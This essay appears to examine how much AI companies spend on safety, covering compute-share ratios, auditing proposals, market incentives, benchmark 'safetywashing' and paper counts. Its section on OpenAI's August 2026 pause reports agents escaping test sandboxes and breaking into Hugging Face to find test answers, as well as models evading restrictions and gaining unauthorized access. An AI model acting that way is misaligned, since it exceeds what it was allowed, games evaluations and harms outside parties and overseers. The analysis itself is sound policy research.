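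Companies have recently released other internal data, but these measure capability. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the trend in his company's pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, followed with a curve of his own in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he remarks that companies rarely share this kind of data. These curves help to compare the strength of the companies' models, but they don't show how much each company spends on controlling its models.

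The companies that don't publish their shares may well have lower ones than Anthropic, since a company with a high share has a reason to publish it, but that is only a guess. A company might also not publish because it has never measured its share, or because a breakdown of its compute would help competitors work out its plans. A small developer that copies safety methods from others could have a low share and a fairly safe product.

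### Why published ratios differ so much

Published ratios of capability spending to safety spending range from about 100:1 to 10,000:1. Much of this hundredfold difference comes from three choices about what to count.

The first choice in comparing capability spending with safety spending is whether to include data centers, which serve customers as well as researchers and cost far more than research alone. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, reports that Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure, with about $448 billion due before the end of 2030. Counting all of that as capability spending would make the ratio of capability to safety spending enormous.

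Estimates of safety spending also differ in what they count. Some include product safety work, such as instruction training and running misuse classifiers. Others count only research on catastrophic risks, or only research at nonprofit organizations.

Estimates also use different units, and a company's safety share can differ depending on whether it is measured in staff, money or compute. Money and compute can give different shares because companies pay different prices for the same compute. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*, a Chinese news item on the company's filing. Of that, $5 billion went on short-term commitments, which cost considerably more than the same compute under multi-year contracts. If safety researchers used the cheaper compute, their share of the spending would be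 smaller than their share of the computing power.

An example based on Anthropic's figures illustrates how much these choices matter. It rounds the quarterly bill to $10 billion and assumes that half of it paid for R&D compute, that the July week was typical, and that an hour on a chip cost the same for every use. R&D compute then cost $5 billion for the quarter. Safety research, at 6%, cost $300 million, or $1.2 billion a year, and capability research cost the other $4.7 billion of the quarterly total. The example also assumes that the safety classifiers cost another $300 million a quarter and that only a fifth of the safety research deals with dangers that customers would not pay to prevent. All of these assumptions are invented, but the 6%, the quarterly bill and the future commitments are Anthropic's.

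| Counted as safety | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research and classifiers: $600 million a quarter | Capability research: $4.7 billion a quarter | 8:1 |
| Safety research: $300 million a quarter | Capability research: $4.7 billion a quarter | 16:1 |
| Safety research: $300 million a quarter | All other compute and infrastructure: $9.7 billion a quarter | 32:1 |
| Safety research: $1.2 billion a year | Commitments due before the end of 2030: $448 billion | 370:1 |
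| Safety research: $1.2 billion a year | All future commitments: $895 billion | 750:1 |
| Research that customers would not pay for: $240 million a year | All future commitments: $895 billion | 3,700:1 |

Counting researchers would give a different ratio again. If 15% of the company's researchers worked on safety, there would be about six other researchers for each safety researcher.

The second row is the best comparison of safety research with capability research, because both sides cover the same period and the same kind of spending. The third row describes the company's priorities more broadly, since chips that serve customers could have been used for safety research. The last three rows are misleading because they compare one year of safety research with many years of construction. The $448 billion is about $105 billion a year when spread over the four and a quarter years to the end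 of 2030, which lowers the ratio from 370:1 to about 90:1. Even that ratio is too high if safety research grows with the company. Safety research is 3% of total spending in the example, and at that rate $27 billion of the $895 billion would pay for it.

Worldwide ratios have the same weaknesses, and they also depend on guesses about what companies spend. Impatient_Longtermist compared Jones's budgets with an estimate of just over $100 million for all AI safety spending in 2024. Against $300 billion of data-center investment, that estimate gives a ratio of 3,000:1. But Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, according to You's analysis. Under the example's assumptions, and with an unchanged safety share, the company's safety research would have used about $75 million of compute in 2024. That would be about three-quarters of the estimated world total, excluding salaries,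 so the estimate probably leaves out most of the work inside companies.

The size of these ratios is therefore weak evidence of whether companies neglect safety. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's revenue was $17 billion that quarter, so the imagined $300 million a quarter for safety research would be less than 2% of revenue.

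### Checking a company's figures

To check Anthropic's 6%, an outsider would need a complete record of what the company's chips did, a rule for classifying the work, and someone independent to apply the rule. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out a procedure for this. It was designed to verify a slowdown in AI development, but it would also show the share of computing used for safety.

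Each company would log every job its chips ran, measured in GPU-hours (one hour of work by one AI chip). The entry for a research job would record its owner, the type of chip, the code and data it used, the job or AI agent that started it, and any further jobs it launched. Because newer chips do more work per hour, the company would convert everything to a common unit. AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into categories.

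Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented company:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capability R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the output later used in training | 2% |
| Non-capability R&D | 4% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

In Dean and Larsen's breakdown, non-capability R&D makes up 4 of the 68 points that go to research, or about 6%. They count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Anthropic reports the same share, using a similar rule. The rule prevents companies from passing off ordinary product development as safety research, but it also excludes real safety advances that make the model more useful.

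About every two weeks, the company would publish the breakdown, an estimate of its error, and descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capability projects chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked. This is a good test for large-scale mislabeling. If a tenth of the compute labeled non-capability served capability research, a sample of 30 would miss all of it only about 4% of the time, assuming the auditor could recognize such a project from its description. If only a fiftieth were mislabeled, the sample would miss it more than half the time.

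Dean and Larsen acknowledge that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic procedure. It could run capability research on computers that the log doesn't cover, or write misleading descriptions of its projects. They think extra auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough for their main purpose of confirming that capability research has fallen from about two-thirds of a company's compute to 20%. It may not be accurate enough to measure the share used for safety research. If the error is six percentage points of all compute, it is larger than the invented company's entire share for non-capability research.

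If governments set a minimum for safety research, companies would be more tempted to relabel other work as safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for minimum shares of compute for customers and for "transparent safety research." Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Taking compute from capability research delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time before each one arrives. Taking it from customers leaves those dates unchanged. Two companies could therefore report the same increase in safety research while only one of them slowed down. To tell them apart, outsiders need to know how each company divides all its compute, including the part that serves customers.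 Gan also finds that fixing a safety share in advance has little downside in his model unless the safety work also advances capabilities, so this result too depends on how the company classifies its projects.

Someone outside the company has to see the evidence. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI was speeding up the company's research, suggests how much the public would learn from such access. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, could publish its main conclusions about risk freely and could disclose that Anthropic had removed material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information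 that could accelerate other AI developers."

That concern is legitimate because a detailed log of research jobs would show competitors which ideas a company considers promising. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive measures, including the distribution of compute, to governments in confidence, and that governments might publish totals for the industry. An industry total would protect trade secrets and settle some of the argument over ratios. But it would also hide which companies spend the least on safety, so customers and investors could not penalize them for it.

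## Safety work that companies have a commercial reason to fund

Customer demand can pay for safety research. Suppose a bank uses an AI agent for 10,000 programming jobs a year, and one job in a hundred contains an error that costs $5,000 to repair. The bank loses $500,000 a year. A model that made half as many errors would save the bank $250,000 a year, so the bank would pay up to that much more for it. If the developer can raise its price by $100,000 a year and has 1,000 such customers, it earns another $100 million a year and will fund any fix that costs less. The same reasoning applies when a model leaks a customer's data or an attacker hijacks the model.

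### What customers will pay for

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to businesses, which "value trust and reliability." Amodei has an interest in saying so, but there is some independent evidence of demand. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) describes an experiment in which people could bid for a guarantee that a personalized AI service would not leak their data. On average they bid about as much as the guarantee was worth in money, and those who chose to use the service bid more. However, the guarantee was perfect, while a real company can only lower the risk, and customers may pay much less for a promise they can't check.

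Consumers also dislike higher prices. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, 69 paying ChatGPT users answered a question about a 25% price rise. 43.5% said they would keep their plan, while the rest would choose a cheaper one, switch to a competitor or stop using AI tools. The sample is small, and the hypothetical price rise didn't come with a safer model. But if most users are this sensitive to price, a developer has to recover its safety spending mainly by keeping customers it would otherwise lose.

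Developers seem to give users roughly the behavior they prefer. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested demand for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with users. Participants slightly disliked a chatbot that the researchers had made more sycophantic. They also chose OpenAI's GPT-5.2 more often than its older GPT-4o, by 5.6 percentage points. These results are consistent with companies already matching the level of sycophancy users like, but that level may still be too high for users' own good, since someone who makes a bad decision after a flattering answer may never blame the chatbot.

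In the best-known case of safety training that also improved a product, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions and called the result InstructGPT (Ouyang et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks that required using only a supplied text, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced fewer toxic answers when instructed to be respectful. The extra training for the largest version took less than 2% of the computing power that GPT-3 had needed.

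OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for its paying customers, as the optimistic view predicts. But InstructGPT was also better at following harmful instructions, and it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when a user explicitly asked for it.

### Who pays when one company builds on another's model

Many companies buy access to a model and build their own product on it. Either the model's provider or the company building on it could pay to prevent an accident, and each might leave it to the other. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), Nikita Tsoy, a researcher at INSAIT in Sofia, works out what both would do if they cared only about profit. The paper gives the example of competing travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot may give unqualified legal advice about canceling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation.

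In Tsoy's model, the provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then negotiates an access fee with each agency. Each agency can add safety training with its own data, and finally the agencies compete for customers. Accidents cost the agencies money but cost the provider nothing directly. In a simple version, an agency's cost of serving one customer is

*c* = *a* + *b*/(*k* + *g*).

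Here *a* is the cost that remains no matter how much training anyone does, and *b* determines how expensive accidents are. The agency's own safety training is *k*, measured in training examples. The provider's training is *g*, measured as the number of the agency's own examples it is worth. General examples are less useful to a travel agency than its own, so *g* grows more slowly than the provider's spending.

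The agency adds examples until the next one would cost more than it saves. That happens when

*k* + *g* = √(*bA*/λ),

where λ is the price of one example and *A* is the profit the agency loses when its cost per customer rises by one unit. If the provider has already done more training than this, the agency adds none.

Competition raises safety spending by raising *A*. An agency that lowers its costs can take customers from its rivals, so it gains more than the industry as a whole does. If five agencies offer trips that are close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas make *A* 3.7 times as large as it would be if the agencies acted together to maximize their joint profit. The amount of safety training each agency aims for rises with the square root of *A*, so it is about 1.9 times as large.

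Adding competitors can, however, reduce safety training, because each agency then serves fewer customers and gains less in total from a saving on each one. With the same formulas and the same degree of similarity, going from two agencies to five lowers the amount of safety training behind each chatbot by about 20%, provided that the agencies still do some of it themselves. Competing agencies spend more on safety training than a cartel of the same size would, but a crowded market can leave each of them with too little profit to spend much.

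The provider earns money from safety only through the access fee. A safer model is worth more to every agency, and the provider gets part of that gain when it negotiates the fee. Suppose the provider charges a subscription, keeps half of the gain, and needs four times as much data to double the effect of its training. It then does only a quarter of the training that would maximize the industry's total profit. The agencies would collectively be willing to pay for more, but each one negotiates separately, after the provider has decided how much training to do.

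In that example, travelers get chatbots that are just as safe, because the agencies make up the difference. But the industry wastes money, because five agencies each pay for work that the provider could have done once. If the provider does all the training, any shortfall leaves travelers with less safe chatbots, but competition also pushes the provider to do more, since every agency will pay for an advantage over its rivals. Tsoy therefore concludes only that the provider may underinvest. In an extension of the model, moving existing liability for accidents from the agencies to the provider changes nothing, because the provider passes the cost back through higher fees.

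Tsoy limits the analysis to fairly small errors that become predictably rarer with more training data, and excludes catastrophic risks. Tsoy also assumes that more safety training never makes the chatbot less useful. These assumptions suit a chatbot that misstates a cancellation policy, but not training a model to refuse to help a paying customer attack someone else.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

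The provider Tsoy describes funds safety because its customers pay for it. By contrast, OpenAI's most visible safety spending of 2026 followed an accident in its own research systems that did not affect customer data or interrupt its products.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the tests in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep the models off the internet. AI agents, most of them running on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, escaped the sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most of the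 agents already had answers that would have passed, but they continued because they had misunderstood the grading.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity on their own network three days later, and the company announced on July 21 that its models were responsible. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity."

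A second problem arose on August 7, when tests of Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model that had no part in the break-in, gave such strong results that the company could not rule out a "critical" level of cyber capability. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, committed it to pausing development at that level. OpenAI delayed the release and told the White House, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports.

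OpenAI described its full response on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, which makes it more capable but can also teach it to cheat. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI had also isolated its research computers more strictly, and many projects involving Astra had to wait until they met the new standard.

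The company also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models use tools. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. When the detectors find something suspicious, larger AI systems examine the model's reasoning and actions and can alert staff. If the staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work.

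OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches. OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its work is monitored, so the monitoring's share of the company's total compute can't be calculated. If the monitored work took up 30% of its R&D compute, as a hypothetical figure, the monitoring would need another 6%, which is the share Anthropic reported for all its safety research. OpenAI told a reporter that it would not pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web.

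Most of this spending paid for security engineering and running safeguards, though *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also giving more compute to research on how its systems reason and act. Outside experts estimated that the compute for investigating the break-in cost $4 million to $15 million (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). The delays to new models probably cost far more, but OpenAI has not given a figure.

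#### What drove the decision

According to Forlini, OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically." Yet in its announcement, OpenAI listed the incident first of two developments that made the work more urgent. Self-protection is a plausible motive. In July the agents had also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, which gives the company a reason to monitor them even if no customer asks for it.

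Reputation probably mattered too. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI was preparing for an expected stock market listing and had recently lost several senior safety staff. Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought more researchers would have left without a pause. He also considered the effort legitimate.

Politicians had begun to act before the announcement. On July 23 two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the break-in (*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*). On August 3 a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). A subpoena followed on August 24 (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

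OpenAI asked California to strengthen an AI safety law that it had lobbied against the year before. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) said a stronger law might help prevent a catastrophe, but might also hinder competitors.

The public evidence can't separate these motives, but a comparison with Anthropic suggests that outside pressure alone doesn't explain the pause. Anthropic was preparing for a stock market listing, faced the same voluntary federal review, and had found that its own models had entered outside systems during tests. It concluded that its existing safeguards were sufficient and that it didn't need to pause. In February it had withdrawn a commitment to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. Anthropic's case was less severe, however, because its models had received internet access by mistake and had not broken out of a sandbox.

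#### Before or after the harm

Most of the funding came after the harm had occurred. OpenAI already monitored many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but it did not apply this monitoring to the tests that led to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. It later calculated that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the unauthorized activity in late May, but the warning did not reach the people who handled the first security incident in July.

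The models that customers use were better protected. When OpenAI reran the test with the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack the computers around it fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI left some safeguards out of the original test because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. But a monitor that only alerts staff would not have lowered the test scores, so that reason doesn't justify leaving one out. The gap in protection is what one would expect if a developer protects its customers first, although haste or poor communication could also have caused it.

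A similar sequence occurred earlier in 2026, with less damage. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for long periods and got around restrictions during internal use. In one case it posted its results on a public website, although its instructions allowed only an internal channel. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests and monitoring based on the failures, and restored limited access.

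The delay of Astra is the main exception, since that model had not harmed anyone. OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company was now willing to stop work over a much smaller failure than the one in July. During the pause, it had AI agents attack its defenses and fixed the flaws they found, then resumed training on October 1, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By late October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, most of which it would probably not have found without the review that followed the break-in.

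### Driverless cars

A driverless taxi company has stronger reasons to prevent accidents. A crash can injure its own passengers, bystanders can see whose car it is, and there is no human driver to blame. Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, as Fortune reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo did the analysis itself, but crashes on public roads leave police and insurance records, so it would be difficult to hide many of them.

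Waymo can also lose business over a near miss. On November 11, 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was injured and no car hit anything. It nevertheless stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By November 30 it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

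Waymo's record is good evidence that a company will invest in safety when its failures are visible. It is weaker evidence that customer demand drives that investment, because passengers can't tell whether a car has 82% fewer crashes than a human driver or only 40% fewer. California could stop part of Waymo's service, whereas OpenAI itself decided when to pause and resume.

Crashes are also frequent enough that Waymo can compare its cars' accident rate with that of human drivers, and its engineers can learn what to fix from each minor accident. An AI developer that wants to prevent a catastrophe has no such record to show its customers, and even the break-in at Hugging Face gave it only one case to learn from.

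### Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, accepted a less capable product to limit harm to people who may never use it. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

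Misuse was a realistic concern. Government agencies that tested the earlier Kimi K3 found it "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it and gave it initial network access, according to TechInformed. Moonshot publishes its models' weights, the files needed to run or modify them, and can't recall them once people have downloaded them. The UK's AI Security Institute warned that the growing cyber capabilities of such models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse," according to The Decoder. Access to the weights could also let a determined user train some of the missing ability back into Kimi K3.1 Pro.

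Few customers had a reason to ask for this change. Most would never notice it, and a security company that tests its clients' networks would rather have the higher score. Moonshot may have wanted to reassure governments or foreign companies that worry about Chinese models, or its staff may simply have wanted to prevent attacks. The company seems to have given up little commercially. Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on December 3 the model led all models with downloadable weights in a general ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's decision shows that a developer will sometimes protect outsiders when it loses little by doing so, but we can't tell from it how much Moonshot would have given up if the removal had meant losing first place.

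### When demand does fund safety

In the bank example, demand leads to safety work because the bank itself pays for the repairs. It would pay little or nothing to prevent harms that affect only other people. A regulator or a court can change this by making a company bear the cost of such harms, as California did when it closed the freeways to Waymo.

The bank also has to be able to tell which model is safer. With 10,000 jobs a year, it will easily notice the difference between 100 failures and 50. But suppose a much worse failure occurs once in a million jobs. The bank would see it about once a century, and could not tell a model with that failure rate from one that was ten times safer. All 1,000 customers together would suffer ten such failures a year, but only the developer could see the pattern. Customers can therefore reward developers for preventing rare failures only if developers share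 their records or an outsider tests the models.

If research visibly saves customers money, the developer has a commercial reason to fund it only to the extent that it receives part of the saving. The 1,000 customers together save $250 million a year, while the developer collects $100 million. A fix that costs $150 million a year is worth making, but the developer will not pay for it unless it can raise its price further or would otherwise lose customers. Tsoy's provider has the same problem when it negotiates with the travel agencies.

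The fix must also preserve most of what customers are paying for. Instruction training did this because it made the model more useful at little cost. Monitoring that uses 20% more computing power is harder to justify commercially, and a developer may be tempted to cut it if its rivals monitor less, unless they all agree to slow down together.

Finally, customer demand works best against small, frequent failures, because customers often learn what to ask for only after something has gone wrong. A bank that loses files this year can demand a better model next year. OpenAI could extend its monitoring after the Hugging Face incident, which did limited damage. To prevent a failure too large to recover from, a developer would have to pay for safety work before any customer had experienced such a failure and learned to ask for protection.

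## Which risks and ethical problems company research covers

Developers' budgets don't show how they divide safety research among risks, but their publications give a rough idea. Several researchers have sorted company papers by topic, and their counts can show which problems companies barely write about. We can't judge from these counts whether the research is divided well, because that depends on whether another dollar would do more good on a different problem.

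### Research on catastrophic risks

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) identifies 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on research that could help prevent large-scale accidents or misuse. It puts each paper in the category that suits it best.

| Category | Aim of the research | Papers |
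|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgments, even where people struggle to judge the answers | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Work out how a model reasons from the numbers inside it | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep models reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 |
| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce attempts to gain resources or control | 3 |
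| Honest AI | Get models to report what they have computed to be true | 3 |
| Safety by design | Find alternatives to current methods that are safer from the start | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms | Build small models that misbehave, in order to study them | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Control | Limit the damage a model can do even if it has bad aims | 0 |

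Delaney and colleagues then asked how each kind of work would benefit a company's reputation, its compliance with regulation or the usefulness of its products. Research on human feedback helps with all three, since it makes chatbots less offensive and much more helpful. Even within this research, they expected companies to favor methods that work now over speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems criticize each other's arguments in front of a human judge.

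Other categories of safety research can cost a company money. The persistence that might lead an AI system to seek power also makes it good at managing a supply chain, so reducing that persistence could make the product worse. A model organism that deceives its developers could alarm the public and encourage new regulation. Delaney and colleagues predicted that model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design would progress slowly unless governments, donors or universities supported them.

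Interpretability doesn't fit this commercial explanation well. It was the second-largest category, although it benefits products only indirectly and few customers would notice. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's values and history may account for much of this research. Their analysis left out the values of companies' staff, which seem to matter in this case.

The absence of papers on control was also a poor predictor of what companies did later. OpenAI monitors its own AI agents, which is control in this sense, and it extended that monitoring after the break-in at Hugging Face.

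A large number of papers can be misleading too. Companies develop safety evaluations partly to reassure customers and regulators with the results. But a failed test may delay a product, so companies also have a reason to make the tests easy. Delaney and colleagues therefore think governments and donors should fund evaluations no matter how much work companies do on them.

### Research on everyday harms

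In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used a broader definition of safety that includes bias, privacy and unreliable answers. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. With the help of AI models, they classified 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research, including 383 from companies.

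Safety made up a larger share of research at companies (about 16%) than at universities (about 12%) when Strauss and colleagues weighted papers by each institution's share of the authors. The companies' safety papers dealt mostly with training models to behave as intended and testing them before release. Strauss and colleagues found much less research on what happens once people use the products.

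They found that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers address high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These are shares of all generative AI research, including capability research, so they make the neglect look worse than shares of safety research would. Comparing individual topics is more informative. The rates below are the weighted counts divided by each group's total.

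| Topic | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, coding errors and other inaccuracies | 16 | 8 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5 | 15 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and cheating on rewards | 4 | 4 |

Companies wrote about inaccurate answers twice as often as universities did, but about misinformation only a third as often. Customer demand would produce this pattern, because customers notice invented facts, while the victim of a phishing email may never have used the model that wrote it. Demand explains companies' limited attention to finance less well, since banks are valuable customers.

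The evidence is suggestive at best, because the rates are based on 24 company papers about inaccuracy and 8 about misinformation, which Strauss and colleagues found by keyword search. Their search for behavioral risks included "addictive" and "sycophancy" but not loneliness. None of the papers they found in that search dealt with addiction or people forming relationships with chatbots.

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy that treats future catastrophes as the main danger from AI. They argue that worry about extinction has drawn researchers away from harms that are already happening. Delaney and colleagues looked only at large-scale risks and found gaps in that research too. The two findings are compatible because companies have two reasons to fund human feedback and testing before release, which improve products and may also reduce catastrophic risks. Few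 customers would pay for research on misinformation or on replacing current training methods.

More recent counts cover the whole field, including universities. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that interpretability and related work fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025. Robustness, defenses, threat modeling and restrictions on what models can do rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of concepts such as agency and optimization, fell from 18% to less than 1%. Shares for years with fewer than 50 papers are unstable, and a falling share doesn't necessarily mean fewer papers. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) counts about 600 safety papers at leading AI conferences in 2022 and more than 2,000 in 2025. Most of the growth went to defending models that people already use.

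### Why papers are a poor measure of spending

Paper counts measure spending only roughly, because one paper may take a single researcher a month and another may take a large team and thousands of chips a year. Companies also keep some research to themselves, more often in some fields than in others. Delaney and colleagues point out that publishing work on robustness can help attackers, and that a method for making models more honest may be too valuable to give to competitors. Interpretability research is safer to publish, so it probably makes up a larger share of these counts than of companies' spending on safety research.

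Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderating and filtering what AI systems produce. Companies still spend heavily on this work, as OpenAI's monitoring shows. Strauss and colleagues' dataset also lacks the main InstructGPT paper, one of the most cited company safety papers.

Counts from company websites have the same weakness. In December 2026 Anthropic's *Research* page listed 50 posts by its alignment team, 39 by the team that stress-tests its models, 35 on interpretability and 30 on societal impacts. These counts don't show whether interpretability gets more money than societal impacts. Anthropic also reported that 6% of its R&D compute went to safety research, but that single total doesn't show how resources were split between topics. A company could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing a breakdown of its safety compute by topic.

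### Safety scores that rise with capability

Companies also report safety progress through benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks used to score models. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked how many of these scores would improve anyway as models became more capable.

They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They arranged these in a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to the same average and spread. Then they calculated the first principal component, *PC*₁, which is the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. The capability score of model *i* is

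score*ᵢ* = (*B* · *PC*₁)*ᵢ*.

This number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by score on each safety test, and measured how well the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. In the table, a higher test score always means a safer model.

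| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long texts (a test for research on supervising stronger AI) | 89% |
| ETHICS | It recognizes everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers of the kind people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups equally when making decisions | 33% |
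| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists attempts to talk it out of refusing | −31% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | It lacks knowledge useful for bioweapons | −88% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests were closely tied to general capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as progress on safety. A company might do this for publicity, or an academic to win a grant.

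Developers may give larger models more safety training, which could produce high correlations by itself. Ren and colleagues therefore checked base models, which have not yet been trained as chatbots. The correlation was still 70% for TruthfulQA and 64% for MT-Bench, so chatbot training can't be the whole explanation.

This partly supports the view that markets will fund safety. A company that builds a more capable model will also get one that repeats fewer misconceptions, even with no safety budget. A donor who funds work to raise TruthfulQA scores is therefore mostly paying for something the market would have supplied. Resistance to jailbreaks doesn't improve automatically with capability, so it requires separate work. More capable models flattered users more and had more dangerous knowledge, so investment in capability increases the need for safety work on both problems.

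Companies may still work on a problem when the correlation with capability is low. For example, they train models to resist jailbreaks because a chatbot that explains how to build a weapon would bring them bad publicity. A danger can also persist despite a high correlation. A model may score well on ETHICS because it knows the moral rules, but still break them. On MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful and power-seeking behavior in text-based games, the correlation with capability was −50%.

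Later researchers have accepted the general warning, and *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) builds on it in an audit of safety tests for AI agents. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks and finds that tests of the same capability usually rank models in a similar order. Tests of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often rank them differently, even when the tests share a label. If these tests all measured general capability, their rankings would agree, so the result fits the finding by Ren and colleagues that bias and resistance to jailbreaks are largely separate from general capability.

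The disagreement also lets a company choose to publish the test on which its model does best. The tests are often narrow, too. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), 143 of 210 safety benchmarks examine only a single exchange with a model, and just 79 base their definitions on an established framework, regulation or social standard. Ren and colleagues measured their correlations on models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama 3, so the exact figures may be different for current models.

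### Anthropic's interpretability team changes course

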